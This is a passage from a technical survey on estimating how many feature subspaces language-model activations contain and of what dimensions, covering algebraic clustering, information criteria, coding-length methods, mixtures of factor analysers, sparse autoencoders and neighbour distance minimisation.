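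This recursion can fail even on perfect data. *Filtrated Algebraic Subspace Clustering* (Tsakiris and Vidal, 2015) points out that data on the line where the two planes cross belong to both planes. If the algorithm assigns them to the plane that contains the two lines, the next round finds a third, "ghost" line there, which raises the total to four.

The recursion is unnecessary if an upper bound $m$ on the number of subspaces is known. The gradients of all the vanishing polynomials of degree $m$ still give each subspace exactly. A program can pick a point, compute its subspace, set aside every point in it and repeat until none remain. The number of rounds is the number of subspaces. Tsakiris and Vidal state the theorem about gradients for subspaces whose intersections are no larger than their dimensions require. Describing the sum model as a union of subspaces violates that assumption, because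 many of the subspaces share a block.

For noise-free data with enough points, the algebra determines which description is correct. Vidal and colleagues note that a union of subspaces has only one decomposition into pieces that cannot be split further, so data from two lines and a plane cannot correctly be described as two planes. The spectral methods have no comparable result. The algebraic theory also covers hyperplanes, whereas the guarantees for sparse subspace clustering require subspace dimensions that are small compared with the number of axes.

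### What noise does to the ranks

If the points move slightly off the axes, to (1, 0.1), (1, −0.1), (0.1, 1) and (−0.1, 1), $V_2$ has full rank. Its singular values are about 1.43, 1.40 and 0.20, whereas an exact polynomial would make one of them zero. The smallest still corresponds to $x_1x_2$, so the right polynomial is easy to find here, but only if we treat 0.20 as zero.

Vidal and colleagues make this decision with a penalty. With the singular values $\sigma_i$ in decreasing order, they choose the cut-off $r$ that minimises

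$$\frac{\sigma_{r+1}^2}{\sum_{i=1}^{r}\sigma_i^2} + \kappa r,$$

where the user sets $\kappa$. They tested it on three videos with 63 to 136 tracked points, each showing two motions. It gave the right number of motions for every $\kappa$ in a tenfold range, and GPCA then put every point in the correct group. This is encouraging, but two is the easiest nontrivial count. In simulations with planes in three dimensions, the error in the planes' orientation rose rapidly as their number went from one to four.

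Part of the trouble is that GPCA does not require the fitted polynomial to factor into linear terms, one for each hyperplane. Ten hyperplanes in seven dimensions take only 60 numbers to specify, but a homogeneous degree-10 polynomial in seven variables has 8,008 coefficients, and most choices of those coefficients give a polynomial that does not factor this way.

Algebra can narrow the choice of rank. Derksen's *Hilbert series of subspace arrangements* gives formulas for the number of linearly independent polynomials of each degree that vanish on a union of subspaces, given the subspaces' dimensions and suitable conditions on how they intersect. For three distinct lines or planes in three dimensions, with no line inside a plane, there are 1, 2, 4 or 7 such polynomials of degree 3 when zero, one, two or three of the subspaces are lines. The rank of $V_3$ must then be 9, 8, 6 or 3, so a noisy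 estimate of 7 cannot be right.

Even so, Tsakiris and Vidal call estimating the number of polynomials from noisy data extremely challenging, and report that small errors in this number can ruin the clustering. The usual practice was to fit a single polynomial, compute its gradient at every point, connect points whose gradients are nearly parallel, and then apply spectral clustering. This is more stable, but it is justified only for hyperplanes, and it loses the main advantage of GPCA, which is that it counts subspaces without clustering.

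Tsakiris and Vidal's own algorithm starts from one data point and finds a polynomial that vanishes on the data and whose gradient at that point defines a hyperplane containing the point's subspace. It restricts the data to that hyperplane and repeats the step until no such polynomial exists. The remaining space is the point's subspace. They prove the algorithm correct for an unknown number of subspaces with different dimensions. Their version for noisy data again ends in spectral clustering, but it beat the best existing methods at separating motions on a standard set of videos.

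### The number of monomials

GPCA's other problem is the number of monomials and activations it needs. Two subspaces in the 4,096-dimensional activation space of Llama-3.1-8B already require 8,390,656 monomials per activation, and fitting hyperplanes requires a similar number of activations. The obvious solution is to project the activations onto fewer dimensions first. Seven are enough for subspaces of dimension 6, like the character-count subspace in Claude 3.5 Haiku.

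| Number of subspaces | Monomials, 4,096 coordinates | Monomials, 7 coordinates |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 8,390,656 | 28 |
| 3 | 11.5 billion | 84 |
| 10 | $3.7 \times 10^{29}$ | 8,008 |
| 100 | $6 \times 10^{203}$ | 1.7 billion |

Projection makes polynomial fitting practical for a handful of subspaces, but not for a hundred. Even in seven coordinates, fitting the 161,700 subspaces in the earlier example of 100 blocks would require about $2.5 \times 10^{28}$ monomials.

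Projection also makes noise more damaging. Two randomly oriented 6-dimensional subspaces of a 4,096-dimensional space meet only at the origin, but after projection to seven dimensions they share at least five dimensions. This overlap is harmless when the polynomials fit exactly, but it makes noisy points from different subspaces much harder to tell apart. Vidal and colleagues acknowledge that it is unclear how to choose a good projection for noisy data, and suggest trying several random ones or using PCA. The later textbook *Generalized Principal Component Analysis* (Vidal, Ma and Sastry, 2016) describes the method as effective when the data are relatively clean and the space has few dimensions. *Filtrated Spectral Algebraic Subspace Clustering* (2015) says that its own method's main weakness is high computational complexity, partly because fitting polynomials takes exponential computation.

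### Minimum effective dimension

*Minimum Effective Dimension for Mixtures of Subspaces* (Huang, Ma and Vidal, 2004) replaces the search for exact ranks with a trade-off between error and "effective dimension", which extends the idea of dimension to a mixture of subspaces of different dimensions. The user sets a maximum error, and the criterion picks the subspaces with the smallest effective dimension among those that fit the data within that error. Unlike many of the likelihood and coding penalties used for the same purpose, the criterion does not assume a particular distribution for the noise.

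One can make the idea concrete by counting numbers, as in the earlier example of 300 points on a line and a plane. It takes $d(D-d)$ numbers to specify a $d$-dimensional subspace of a $D$-dimensional space, and $d$ more to locate each point in it. If subspace $i$ has dimension $d_i$ and contains $N_i$ of the $N$ points, the average per point is

$$\frac{1}{N}\left(\sum_i d_i(D - d_i) + \sum_i N_i d_i\right).$$

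For the line and the plane this is 454/300, or about 1.5, while a single three-dimensional subspace scores 3.

Huang and colleagues combined their criterion with GPCA in an algorithm called robust GPCA, which estimates both the number of subspaces and their dimensions without iterating. They tested it on noisy synthetic data and on segmenting motions, images and videos. These problems are much smaller than finding subspaces in a language model's activations.

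The answer can depend on the sample size as well as on the permitted error, even when the model stays the same. Suppose that the seven weekday clusters lie in one plane of a 4,096-dimensional space, and that the permitted error covers the spread within each cluster. By the count above, describing the activations with one plane takes $8{,}188 + 2N$ numbers, and describing them with seven lines takes $28{,}665 + N$. The plane takes fewer numbers when there are fewer than 20,477 activations, and the seven lines take fewer when there are more.

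### The row echelon method

In *Binary Reduced Row Echelon Form Approach for Subspace Segmentation*, Aldroubi and Sekmen use row reduction instead of polynomials. Row reduction is the elimination procedure used to solve linear equations by hand. They apply it to a matrix whose columns are the data points. This selects some of the points as a basis and expresses every other point as a combination of them.

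Suppose the basis consists of (0, 0, 1) from a line and (1, 0, 0) and (0, 1, 0) from a plane. Another point on the line, (0, 0, 2), is a multiple of the first basis point, while (1, 1, 0) is the sum of the other two. The number of nonzero coefficients gives the dimension of a point's subspace, here 1 and 2, and the number of different patterns of nonzero coefficients gives the number of subspaces. Without noise, the answer is exact if there are enough points in general position and the subspaces are independent, meaning the dimension of their combined span equals the sum of their dimensions.

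That condition is strict. Three lines in a plane violate it, although GPCA handles them easily. Feature subspaces in superposition would also violate it if their dimensions added up to more than the number of axes.

Noise makes all the coefficients nonzero, so one has to set the small ones to zero. Aldroubi and Sekmen bound the resulting error in terms of the smallest singular value of the basis, which shrinks as the angles between the subspaces get smaller. For points of length one and noise of size 0.01 in both the point and the basis, the bound is about 0.06 when that singular value is 0.5, but 1.2 when it is 0.1, a level at which noise could hide many of the true coefficients.

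In their test on videos, they supplied the number of subspaces and the dimension, and used row reduction only to find a starting point for an iterative algorithm. The average error was 11.45% for videos with two motions and very high for videos with three. Their non-algebraic method, in *Nearness to Local Subspace Algorithm for Subspace and Motion Segmentation* (Aldroubi and Sekmen, 2012), classified 99.43% of points correctly on the two-motion videos, but it also needs the dimension in advance. Neither experiment tested whether row reduction can count subspaces in noisy data.

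### Polynomials on network activations

No one appears to have used GPCA, robust GPCA or the row echelon method to count feature subspaces in a language model. The closest work, *Approximating Latent Manifolds in Neural Networks via Vanishing Ideals* (Pelleriti, Zimmer and colleagues, 2025), studies image classifiers. It takes activations from the middle of ResNets and reduces them to 128 dimensions with PCA. For each class of image, it then looks for polynomials of degree up to 5 that are nearly zero on that class's activations.

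Pelleriti and colleagues removed about half the layers of a network trained to recognise 100 classes and replaced them with a layer of these polynomials and a linear classifier. Accuracy fell only from 74.8% to 74.0%. The method also handled the growth in monomials by looking for polynomials with few terms. There are about 309 million monomials of degree 5 in 128 variables, but the reported polynomials needed at most 8,386 monomials.

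However, the experiment does not count subspaces. The class labels were known, and the polynomials could describe curved surfaces as well as flat ones, so their degree does not indicate the number of subspaces. Pelleriti and colleagues kept the polynomials that best distinguished the classes, which is impossible when the groups are unknown. They had to select because polynomials that vanish exactly on the samples describe only those points, while the full set of nearly vanishing polynomials typically generates every polynomial, so no point is a zero of all of them. They suggest transformers, the type of network behind most language models, for future work.

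## Choosing the number and dimensions by likelihood and description length

Likelihood and description-length methods include noise in the model and score a set of subspaces by how well it predicts or compresses the data. An extra subspace or dimension is worth keeping if it saves more bits in encoding the data than it takes to describe. These methods therefore measure error and complexity in the same unit, which the spectral and polynomial methods do not.

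A model's likelihood is the probability, or probability density, that it assigns to the data. The best code for a model uses about $-\log_2 p$ bits for data of probability $p$, so a higher likelihood means a shorter encoding. A penalty for the number of parameters accounts for the bits needed to describe the model itself. With natural logarithms, the unit is the nat, about 1.44 bits.

### Choosing the dimension of one subspace

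*Detection of signals by information theoretic criteria* (Wax and Kailath, 1985) estimates the number of signals reaching an array of sensors. With $p$ sensors and $k$ signals, the measurements lie in a $k$-dimensional subspace, apart from noise that is equally strong in every direction. PCA should therefore find $k$ large variances and $p-k$ equal small ones. In a finite sample the small ones are never exactly equal, and older tests needed a threshold to decide whether they were close enough to treat as equal.

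Wax and Kailath replaced the threshold with two general rules for choosing between models, the Akaike information criterion (AIC) and minimum description length (MDL). Let $g_k$ be the geometric mean of the $p-k$ smallest variances, $a_k$ their arithmetic mean and $N$ the number of samples. The estimate is the $k$ that minimises one of

$$\mathrm{AIC}(k) = -2N(p-k)\log\frac{g_k}{a_k} + 2k(2p-k),$$

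$$\mathrm{MDL}(k) = -N(p-k)\log\frac{g_k}{a_k} + \tfrac{1}{2}\,k(2p-k)\log N.$$

The two means agree only if the variances are equal, so the first term measures how far the remaining directions are from pure noise. The second term penalizes the number of free parameters, $k(2p-k)$. These formulas are for complex-valued signals. For real data such as activations, the first term is half as large and the parameter count is $pk - k(k-1)/2$.

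Suppose that real-valued data in ten dimensions have variances of 10, 8, 6, 4 and 2 along five signal directions and 1 along five noise directions. With 100 samples, and ignoring random variation in the measured variances, including the fifth signal direction raises the log-likelihood by 11.6 nats and adds six parameters. AIC's penalty is equivalent to one nat per parameter, or 6 nats in total, so AIC selects five dimensions. MDL's penalty is $\tfrac{1}{2}\log 100 = 2.3$ nats per parameter, or 13.8 in total, so MDL selects four. With more than about 125 samples, MDL also selects five.

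Given enough data, MDL is the safer choice. *Determining the Number of Signals by Information Theoretic Criteria* (Wax and Kailath, 1983) proved that MDL's estimate converges to the true number of signals, while AIC tends to overestimate it. Once $k$ covers all the signals, further dimensions fit only noise, and they increase the likelihood by about the same amount at any sample size. MDL's penalty grows with $\log N$ and eventually exceeds that gain, but AIC's penalty does not depend on $N$. The choice is less clear with limited data. *On information theoretic criteria for determining the number of signals* (1990) reports that AIC tends to overestimate even when the signals are strong, and that MDL tends to underestimate when they are weak or moderate.

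MDL's penalty also appears in the Bayesian information criterion (BIC), which approximates the probability of the data under a model after averaging over all its parameter values. A model with more dimensions can fit more data sets, so it assigns less probability to each. Minka, in *Automatic choice of dimensionality for PCA*, worked out a more accurate approximation:

$$p(D \mid k) \approx p(U)\Big(\prod_{j=1}^{k}\lambda_j\Big)^{-N/2}\hat v^{\,-N(d-k)/2}\,(2\pi)^{(m+k)/2}\,|A_Z|^{-1/2}\,N^{-k/2}.$$

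Here $d$ is the number of coordinates, $\lambda_j$ are the variances in decreasing order and $\hat v$ is the average of the variances left out. The prior density $p(U)$ treats all orientations of the subspace alike, $m = dk - k(k+1)/2$ is the number of parameters that fix the orientation, and $|A_Z|$ measures how precisely the data determine it. BIC keeps only the terms that grow with $N$. The difference matters in small samples. In a test with 10 points in 15 dimensions, BIC did poorly, and so did cross-validation, which scores each candidate dimension on held-out data. Across all the simulations, Minka's formula was clearly the best of the methods compared. *Automatic PCA Dimension Selection for High Dimensional Data and Small Sample Sizes* (Hoyle, 2008) examines the difficulties that remain for this kind of approximation when there are many dimensions and few samples.

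Minka warns that such rules are designed to describe the data accurately, which may not be what someone extracting features needs. On 301 photographs of faces, the formula chose 120 dimensions, far more than one would use for feature extraction. Minka also took this as a sign that the model, a single subspace with uniform Gaussian noise, does not suit faces.

Large samples of activations make this problem worse. For 100 million activations from Gemma-2-2B, each with 2,304 coordinates, the BIC penalty for one more dimension is about 21,000 nats. A direction with only 3% more variance than the average of the rest would raise the log-likelihood enough to offset that penalty. Unless the noise has almost exactly the same variance in every direction, BIC will keep a great many directions that no one would call features.

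### Lossy coding length for several subspaces

A real number has infinitely many digits, so encoding activations exactly would take infinitely many bits. Ma, Derksen and colleagues (2006), in *Segmentation of Multivariate Mixed Data via Lossy Data Coding and Compression*, therefore allow an average squared error of $\varepsilon^2$ per vector, called the distortion. For a group of $m$ vectors with $n$ coordinates and mean zero, stored as the columns of $V$, they give the coding length

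$$L(V) = \frac{m+n}{2}\,\log_2\det\left(I + \frac{n}{m\varepsilon^2}\,VV^\top\right).$$

The formula comes from packing spheres of radius $\varepsilon$ into the region that the vectors occupy. To locate a vector to within the permitted error, it is enough to name its sphere, which takes the logarithm of the number of spheres. In terms of the variances $\lambda_i$ along the group's principal components, this is

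$$R = \frac{1}{2}\sum_i \log_2\left(1 + \frac{n\lambda_i}{\varepsilon^2}\right)$$

bits per vector. Naming the spheres takes $mR$ bits, and describing the principal axes takes another $nR$. Directions with variance far below $\varepsilon^2/n$ add almost nothing, so a group that is nearly flat is cheap to encode.

If the data are split into groups $W_1,\dots,W_k$, each vector also needs a label. The total is

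$$L^s = \sum_{i=1}^{k}\left[L(W_i) - |W_i|\log_2\frac{|W_i|}{m}\right],$$

where $|W_i|$ is the size of group $i$ and $m$ is now the number of vectors in the whole data set. A split is worthwhile if it makes the groups so much flatter that the saving exceeds the cost of the labels.

The number of subspaces that gives the shortest description depends on the distortion $\varepsilon$, even when the data contain no noise. An example is a large set of points on two perpendicular lines in a plane, with half the points on each line and variance $\sigma^2$ along each. Encoding the lines separately takes $\tfrac{1}{2}\log_2(1 + 2\sigma^2/\varepsilon^2)$ bits per point, plus one bit for the label. Encoding the plane as a whole takes $\log_2(1 + \sigma^2/\varepsilon^2)$ bits per point. If $\sigma$ is ten times $\varepsilon$, two lines are the better description, at 4.8 bits per point against 6.7 for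 the plane. If $\sigma$ is twice $\varepsilon$, the plane is better, at 2.3 bits against 2.6.

Checking every possible grouping is out of the question, so Ma and colleagues use a greedy algorithm:

1. Start with every vector in a group of its own.
2. Merge the two groups whose union reduces the total coding length most.
3. Repeat until no merger reduces it.

The number of groups left is the estimate. PCA on each group, with a cut-off based on $\varepsilon$, gives the dimensions.

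In simulations, the algorithm found the right number of subspaces and the right dimensions in all 25 trials of each of five configurations, and put at least 90% of the points in the right group. The hardest configuration had subspaces of dimensions 7, 5, 2, 1 and 1 in an eight-dimensional space, with added noise and 100 points per dimension. The algorithm also tolerated outliers when 300 random points were added to 358 points from two lines and a plane. It still found all three and put the random points in a fourth group.

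In these trials, however, Ma and colleagues set $\varepsilon$ to the true noise level, which is unknown for activations. They also tested how far $\varepsilon$ could vary before the answer changed. For a plane and two lines in three dimensions, the largest workable value was about 300 times the smallest. For the configuration with five subspaces, it was less than six times the smallest. The number of groups need not fall steadily as $\varepsilon$ grows. In another test with two lines and a plane, the number went from one group per point to a single three-dimensional group, then to the correct three, then back to one. Ma and colleagues suggest looking for a number that stays the same over a wide range of $\varepsilon$. They mention that an extra penalty could select $\varepsilon$ automatically, but leave the choice to the user.

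The greedy search also needs many points. With 1,200 points from three subspaces, each with half as many dimensions as the whole space, it succeeded in spaces of up to 56 dimensions, where each subspace had about 14 points per dimension. In larger spaces, it stopped at groupings with a longer code than the true one, so the search failed rather than the criterion. Its running time for $m$ points in $n$ dimensions grows with $m^3 + m^2n^3$, which is around $7\times10^{18}$ for 10,000 activations of Llama-3.1-8B. By comparison, Ma and colleagues segmented photographs using 1,000 image patches reduced to eight dimensions.

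### Mixtures of factor analysers on language models

Fitting a fixed number of regions by gradient descent is far more practical at this scale. The relative of the union model that Shafran and colleagues fitted to Llama-3.1-8B and Gemma-2-2B is called a mixture of factor analysers. It assumes that a network produces each activation by choosing one of $K$ regions, with probability $\pi_k$ for region $k$, and then drawing

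$$x = \mu_k + W_k z + \epsilon, \qquad z \sim \mathcal{N}(0, I), \quad \epsilon \sim \mathcal{N}(0, \Psi).$$

The vector $\mu_k$ is the region's centre, and the columns of $W_k$ span its directions of variation. The diagonal matrix $\Psi$ allows a different amount of noise in each coordinate, but is the same for all regions. The fitted subspaces need not pass through the origin, because each region has its own centre.

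Shafran and colleagues trained each model to maximise the likelihood of 100 million activations, but they set both $K$ and the rank of ten by hand. Reconstruction error does not show where to stop increasing $K$. At Gemma's layer 6, it fell by 18% between 1,000 and 8,000 regions and by another 11% between 8,000 and 32,000. It was also still falling at Gemma's layer 18 and Llama's layer 22, but at Llama's layer 8 the last two values are equal after rounding. They write that SAEs reconstructed activations better in every setting, but in their table the largest mixture has the lower error at two of the four layers.

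Using more regions did not consistently help to steer the models' output, which suggests that the added regions mostly subdivide concepts. In the models with 8,000 regions, 61% of the regions examined shared a theme with at least one of their three nearest neighbours. For example, one group of neighbouring regions covered different emotions. The number of regions is therefore a poor estimate of the number of features.

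The number of regions needed differed between two benchmarks, RAVEL and MCQA. Both test whether a researcher can find the part of an activation that carries some piece of information and change the model's answer by editing it. In RAVEL the information is the country, continent or language that goes with an entity, and in MCQA it is the position of the right answer in a multiple-choice question. Shafran and colleagues trained much smaller mixtures for these tests, with 25 or 50 regions for RAVEL and 100 or 250 for MCQA, and reported the best-scoring combination of $K$ and rank. A single factor analyser of the same rank matched the mixture on RAVEL, but on MCQA it scored only 35.0% for Gemma, compared with 80.2% for the mixture, and 34.8% for Llama, compared with 70.5%.

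Shafran and colleagues conclude that harder tasks need local structure. But the single analyser had only 25 or 50 directions in total, while the mixture had that many in each region. PCA, which also has no regions, scored 77.9% on MCQA for Gemma and 74.3% for Llama, where it beat the mixture. The single analyser may have failed because it had too few directions, so its failure is weak evidence that the activations form many separate groups.

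A mixture is also the wrong model if each activation is a sum of contributions from several subspaces. Fel and colleagues tested a mixture on synthetic data made by adding points from a few known manifolds, and it recovered only 38% of the variance of the individual contributions. A mixture's weights give the probability that each region alone produced the activation, so they cannot represent several regions contributing at once. Adding up the contributions of the learned subspaces raised the figure to 88%, which suggests that the mixture had largely found the right subspaces but combined them wrongly.

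### What BIC would require of a mixture

One could in principle choose $K$ with BIC. For Gemma-2-2B, a region of rank 10 has 2,304 parameters for its centre and 23,040 for its directions. Rotating the ten directions among themselves leaves the model unchanged, which removes 45 free parameters, and the region's probability adds one, for a total of 25,300. With 100 million activations, the BIC penalty is $\tfrac{1}{2}\log 10^8 = 9.2$ nats per parameter, or about 233,000 nats per region.

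| Regions | Activations per region | Penalty per activation (nats) | Error, layer 6 | Error, layer 18 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 100,000 | 2.3 | 1.098 | 5.430 |
| 8,000 | 12,500 | 18.6 | 0.896 | 4.678 |
| 32,000 | 3,125 | 74.6 | 0.800 | 4.477 |

An additional region is thus worthwhile at $K = 32{,}000$ only if it improves the log-likelihood by about 75 nats for each activation it covers, or about 0.03 nats for each of the 2,304 coordinates. If the noise were equally strong in all coordinates, and the benefit came only from smaller errors, the log-likelihood per activation would rise by 1,152 times the logarithm of the ratio of old to new errors. Going from 8,000 to 32,000 regions would then gain about 131 nats at layer 6 and 51 at layer 18, while the penalty would rise by 56 nats. On this rough estimate, BIC would favor the larger model at layer 6, and possibly one larger still, and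 would rate the two models about equally at layer 18.

The estimate treats the activations as independent, but neighbouring tokens come from the same text and share its topic and style, so their activations are dependent. Wax and Kailath note that Schwarz's derivation of the penalty applies only to independent observations. Rissanen's derivation from code lengths is more general, but the likelihood it uses would still have to account for the dependence, and the mixture's likelihood does not, because it treats every activation as an independent draw.

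Suppose, as an extreme case, that the 100 million activations were really 10 million, each repeated ten times. The repetition would multiply the apparent gain in log-likelihood by ten and the penalty by only 1.14. If each activation were counted once, the penalty for moving from 8,000 to 32,000 regions would be about 489 nats per activation, far more than the gain of 131 at layer 6, so BIC would choose the smaller model. Real tokens are not copies of each other, and it is unclear how many independent observations 100 million of them amount to. Until someone can estimate that number, a value of $K$ chosen by BIC is likely to be too high.

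### Description length for sparse autoencoders

SAEs have a similar problem with dictionary size, since a larger dictionary usually allows the same error with fewer active directions. If only error and sparsity count, the best SAE is extremely wide, with something close to one direction per activation. Ayonrinde, Pearce and Sharkey (2024), in *Interpretability as Compression*, suggest choosing the SAE that encodes activations in the fewest bits at a fixed error. An activation with $L_0$ active directions out of $D$ takes at most about

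$$L_0\,(B + \log_2 D)$$

bits, where $B$ is the precision of each coefficient and $\log_2 D$ the cost of saying which direction it belongs to.

For a GPT-2 SAE with 25,000 directions, 65 of them active, and 7 bits per coefficient, this gives 1,405 bits per token. Sending the activation's 768 numbers at the same precision takes 5,376 bits. For the opposite extreme, a dictionary with one entry for every possible text of 128 tokens, Ayonrinde and colleagues report 13,993 bits, but they multiply two terms that their formula adds. Adding them gives about 2,006 bits. The SAE still has the shortest code, but by a smaller margin, and it is the only one of the three that loses information.

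Description length penalizes larger dictionaries only mildly. Doubling the GPT-2 dictionary adds one bit per active direction, and the larger dictionary gives the shorter code if it needs three fewer active directions. Storing the dictionary adds little to the code length when the data set is large. At 7 bits per number, 25,000 directions of 768 numbers take 134 million bits, or 1.3 bits per token over 100 million tokens.

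Description length does discourage some needless splitting of features. Suppose that two features are each present in 10% of activations, independently of each other. An SAE can use one direction for each, or three directions for "only the first", "only the second" and "both". The second scheme is sparser, with 0.19 active directions on average instead of 0.20, but encoding which directions are active takes 0.954 bits instead of 0.938. If the two features instead occur together in 8% of activations, the three-direction scheme takes only 0.685 bits and has the shorter description. Minimising description length can therefore result in a frequent combination being counted as a separate feature.

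Ayonrinde and colleagues tried the full procedure only on images of handwritten digits. They trained SAEs of different widths to the same error and found that an intermediate width gave the shortest description. The directions at that width looked like pen strokes, while wider SAEs learned nearly whole digits and narrower ones learned small fragments. They also cite earlier experiments on synthetic data in which entropy dipped at the correct dictionary size. These results are promising, but they do not establish that description length would be shortest at the correct width in a language model.

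Later work differs on whether the dictionary should count at all. *The Rate-Distortion-Polysemanticity Tradeoff in SAEs* (2026) leaves the SAE's parameters out of the cost and measures the rest by the number of active directions, so nothing in that measure limits the width. *On the Sparsity-Storage-Accuracy Tradeoff in Parsimoniously Activated Dictionary Learning* (2026) includes an explicit charge for each direction. It minimises

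$$\|X - DR\|_F^2 + \lambda_1\|R\|_1 + \sum_{k=1}^{K}\|r_k\|_\infty,$$

where $X$ holds the data, $D$ the dictionary and $R$ the coefficients. The last term adds up the largest absolute coefficient of each direction across the whole data set. It is zero only for directions that no data point uses, so training can remove directions that do not pay their way. The number that remains still depends on how the three terms are weighted.

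Fel and colleagues extend description length from directions to blocks. Their total has four parts: which blocks are active, the coordinates inside them, the remaining error, and a share of the dictionary. Using blocks makes the first part much shorter. Identifying 64 active directions out of 32,768 takes about 664 bits, but if the same directions form blocks of four, identifying 16 active blocks out of 8,192 takes about 164 bits. Larger blocks also leave less error, but each active block has more coordinates to encode.

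They set the permitted error by degrading the activations of the vision model DINOv3 until performance on other tasks suffered. Image classification and segmentation hardly suffered as long as the degraded activations kept 80% of the variance, while depth estimation required about 90%. Setting the error this way is more principled than guessing the noise level, though different tasks give different values. With 20% error allowed, blocks of two to four dimensions gave the shortest descriptions, shorter than an SAE's at every dictionary size and sparsity they tried. The best block size fell somewhat as the dictionary grew, and all blocks in a dictionary had the same size, so the result is a typical dimension for DINOv3's features rather than an estimate for each one.

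## Learning blocks of directions that are added together

If activations follow the sum model, neither the regions of a mixture nor the directions of an SAE match the features one to one. A more direct approach is to learn the blocks of directions. Ideally, training would also determine how many blocks there are and how many dimensions each has.

Blocks separate two questions that an SAE treats as one: which features are present, and what value each of them takes. Few features are present at once, so it makes sense to penalise the number of active blocks. Once a feature is present, all the coordinates in its block may be nonzero, and there is no reason to penalise them one by one. Fel and colleagues derive such a penalty from a probabilistic model. Suppose that each block is active with probability $\pi$, that the coordinates of an active block are spread evenly over a ball of volume $v$,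 and that the noise has variance $\sigma^2$ in every direction. The most probable explanation of an activation $x$ then minimises

$$\tfrac12\Big\|x-\sum_j V_j z_j\Big\|^2+\lambda\,\#\{j: z_j\neq 0\},\qquad \lambda=\sigma^2\log\Big(\frac{1-\pi}{\pi}\,v\Big).$$

An extra block has to reduce the error more to be worth switching on when blocks are rarer or the data is noisier. But this derivation takes the blocks as given, so it does not determine their number or width.

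### Why single directions overcount

Dalili and Mahdavi give two reasons why an SAE spends more directions on a feature than the feature has dimensions. One is geometric. To pass within 0.1 of every point on a circle of radius 1, one needs 16 lines through the origin, and to pass within 0.01 one needs 158. If two directions can be active together, two are enough for any accuracy. In general, suppose a feature of size $t$ varies in all $d$ dimensions of its subspace, and the SAE uses at most $k<d$ directions for it at a time. To keep the error below $\varepsilon$, the SAE then needs at least

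$$C\left(\frac{t}{\varepsilon}\right)^{(d-k)/k}$$

directions, where $C$ does not depend on $\varepsilon$. For a three-dimensional feature with one active direction at a time, making the error ten times smaller raises this minimum a hundredfold.

The other reason is the penalty on the coefficients, which applies even when enough directions can be active. For example, a point at distance 1 from the origin, halfway between two perpendicular directions, needs a coefficient of 0.71 on each, or 1.41 in total. With a third direction pointing straight at it, the point needs a coefficient of only 1, so adding that direction lowers the penalty without adding to the span. Dalili and Mahdavi prove that any extra direction in the subspace lowers the loss in this way if the penalty is not too strong. Their proof covers SAEs that penalise the sum of the coefficients, but not those that allow a fixed number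 of active directions.

### Neighbour distance minimisation

*Decomposing Representation Space into Interpretable Subspaces with Unsupervised Learning* (Huang and Hahn, 2025) divides the whole activation space into perpendicular subspaces and lets the data influence their number and sizes. Its method, neighbour distance minimisation (NDM), assumes that features come in groups whose members exclude one another. For example, if the previous token is "the", it cannot be any other token. A network can pack many features from the same group into a few dimensions because they are never active together. Features from different groups can be active together, so the network benefits from keeping the groups' subspaces perpendicular.

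Suppose three features of one group lie along three directions in a horizontal plane, and the features of a second group lie along the vertical axis. Each activation is the sum of one feature from each group. The activations fall on three lines when projected onto the horizontal plane, so each has a close neighbour. Projecting them onto a vertical plane mixes the two groups and spreads the activations over the whole plane, so their neighbours are farther away. The correct division of the space is therefore the one that makes the distances between neighbours small.

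NDM searches for it as follows:

1. Divide the axes into small groups of equal size, each of which spans a subspace.
2. Apply a rotation $R$ to all activations, and find each activation's nearest neighbour within each subspace.
3. Adjust $R$ to reduce the average distance to these neighbours.
4. At regular intervals, estimate the mutual information between every two subspaces, which measures how much the coordinates in one reveal about those in the other. Divide it by the two subspaces' combined dimension, and merge pairs for which the result exceeds a threshold.
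5. Continue until no pair exceeds the threshold.

Steps 2 and 3 minimise

$$\frac1N\sum_{s=1}^{S}\sum_{n=1}^{N}\big\|\hat h_n^{(s)}-\hat h_{n^*}^{(s)}\big\|\quad\text{subject to}\quad R^\top R=I,$$

where $\hat h_n^{(s)}$ is the part of the rotated activation $n$ that lies in subspace $s$, and $n^*$ is its nearest neighbour there. Huang and Hahn also offer an interpretation that does not depend on exclusive features. Small distances to neighbours indicate low entropy, and a rotation leaves the entropy of the whole activation unchanged. Lowering the entropy of the parts therefore reduces the total dependence between them. This argument is loose, since the entropy estimate uses the logarithm of the distance and the training objective does not, but Huang and Hahn found that adding the logarithm did not help.

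The user of NDM sets the starting size and the merging threshold, and the data determine which subspaces merge. Each final subspace has a dimension that is a multiple of the starting size, and the dimensions add up to the number of axes. NDM can never produce more subspaces than axes, so it cannot represent feature subspaces in superposition.

Huang and Hahn first tested NDM on a small network that compresses 40 features into 12 dimensions. The features form two groups of 20, with at most one feature active per group. The network learned to give each group its own five-dimensional subspace and left two dimensions unused. NDM separated the groups almost perfectly but returned subspaces of six dimensions each, because it has to assign every dimension to a subspace. It also could not have returned five, since it started from two-dimensional subspaces. In data this clean, PCA within each returned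 subspace should reveal the unused direction, so the error is easy to correct.

With four groups, it was easy to tell which subspaces to merge, because the normalised mutual information was 0.55 and 0.49 for the two pairs that belonged together and below 0.03 for every other pair. In larger tests, with 160 features in 32 dimensions and 400 in 64, the final division was close to the true one but not exact. Huang and Hahn attribute most of the errors to rotations that got stuck before separating every group, rather than to the mutual information estimate.

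The assumption that subspaces are perpendicular can also fail. When Huang and Hahn limited the four-group network to 10 dimensions, it placed two of the groups in overlapping subspaces. A language model with more features than it has room for could do the same.

### Neighbour distance minimisation on GPT-2

GPT-2's true feature groups are unknown, so Huang and Hahn tested whether each subspace carries one kind of information. Earlier researchers had worked out how GPT-2 Small completes certain sentences, such as "The war lasted from the year 1732 to the year 17", where it gives higher probability to numbers above 32. Huang and Hahn ran this sentence again with 01 in place of 32, copied one subspace's coordinates from the second run into the first, and measured how much the probability of numbers above 32 fell. In layer 9, copying one 64-dimensional subspace lowered it by 30 percentage points,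 while copying any of the other 12 subspaces lowered it by no more than 6.

They ran five tests of this kind and measured how concentrated the effects were with the Gini coefficient, which is 0 if all subspaces have the same effect and close to 1 if a single subspace has all the effect. They also computed the coefficient for the effect per dimension and per unit of variance, because one very large subspace would otherwise score well. On average, NDM scored 0.71, subspaces built from clustered SAE directions scored 0.56, and PCA, random rotations and the original axes scored 0.38 or less.

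Both leading scores come from the best of many settings, chosen on the same five tests. But 22 of the 24 settings for NDM scored above 0.56, so its advantage does not depend on picking the best setting. Without the adjustments for dimension and variance, however, the clustered SAE directions scored higher than NDM in two of the five tests.

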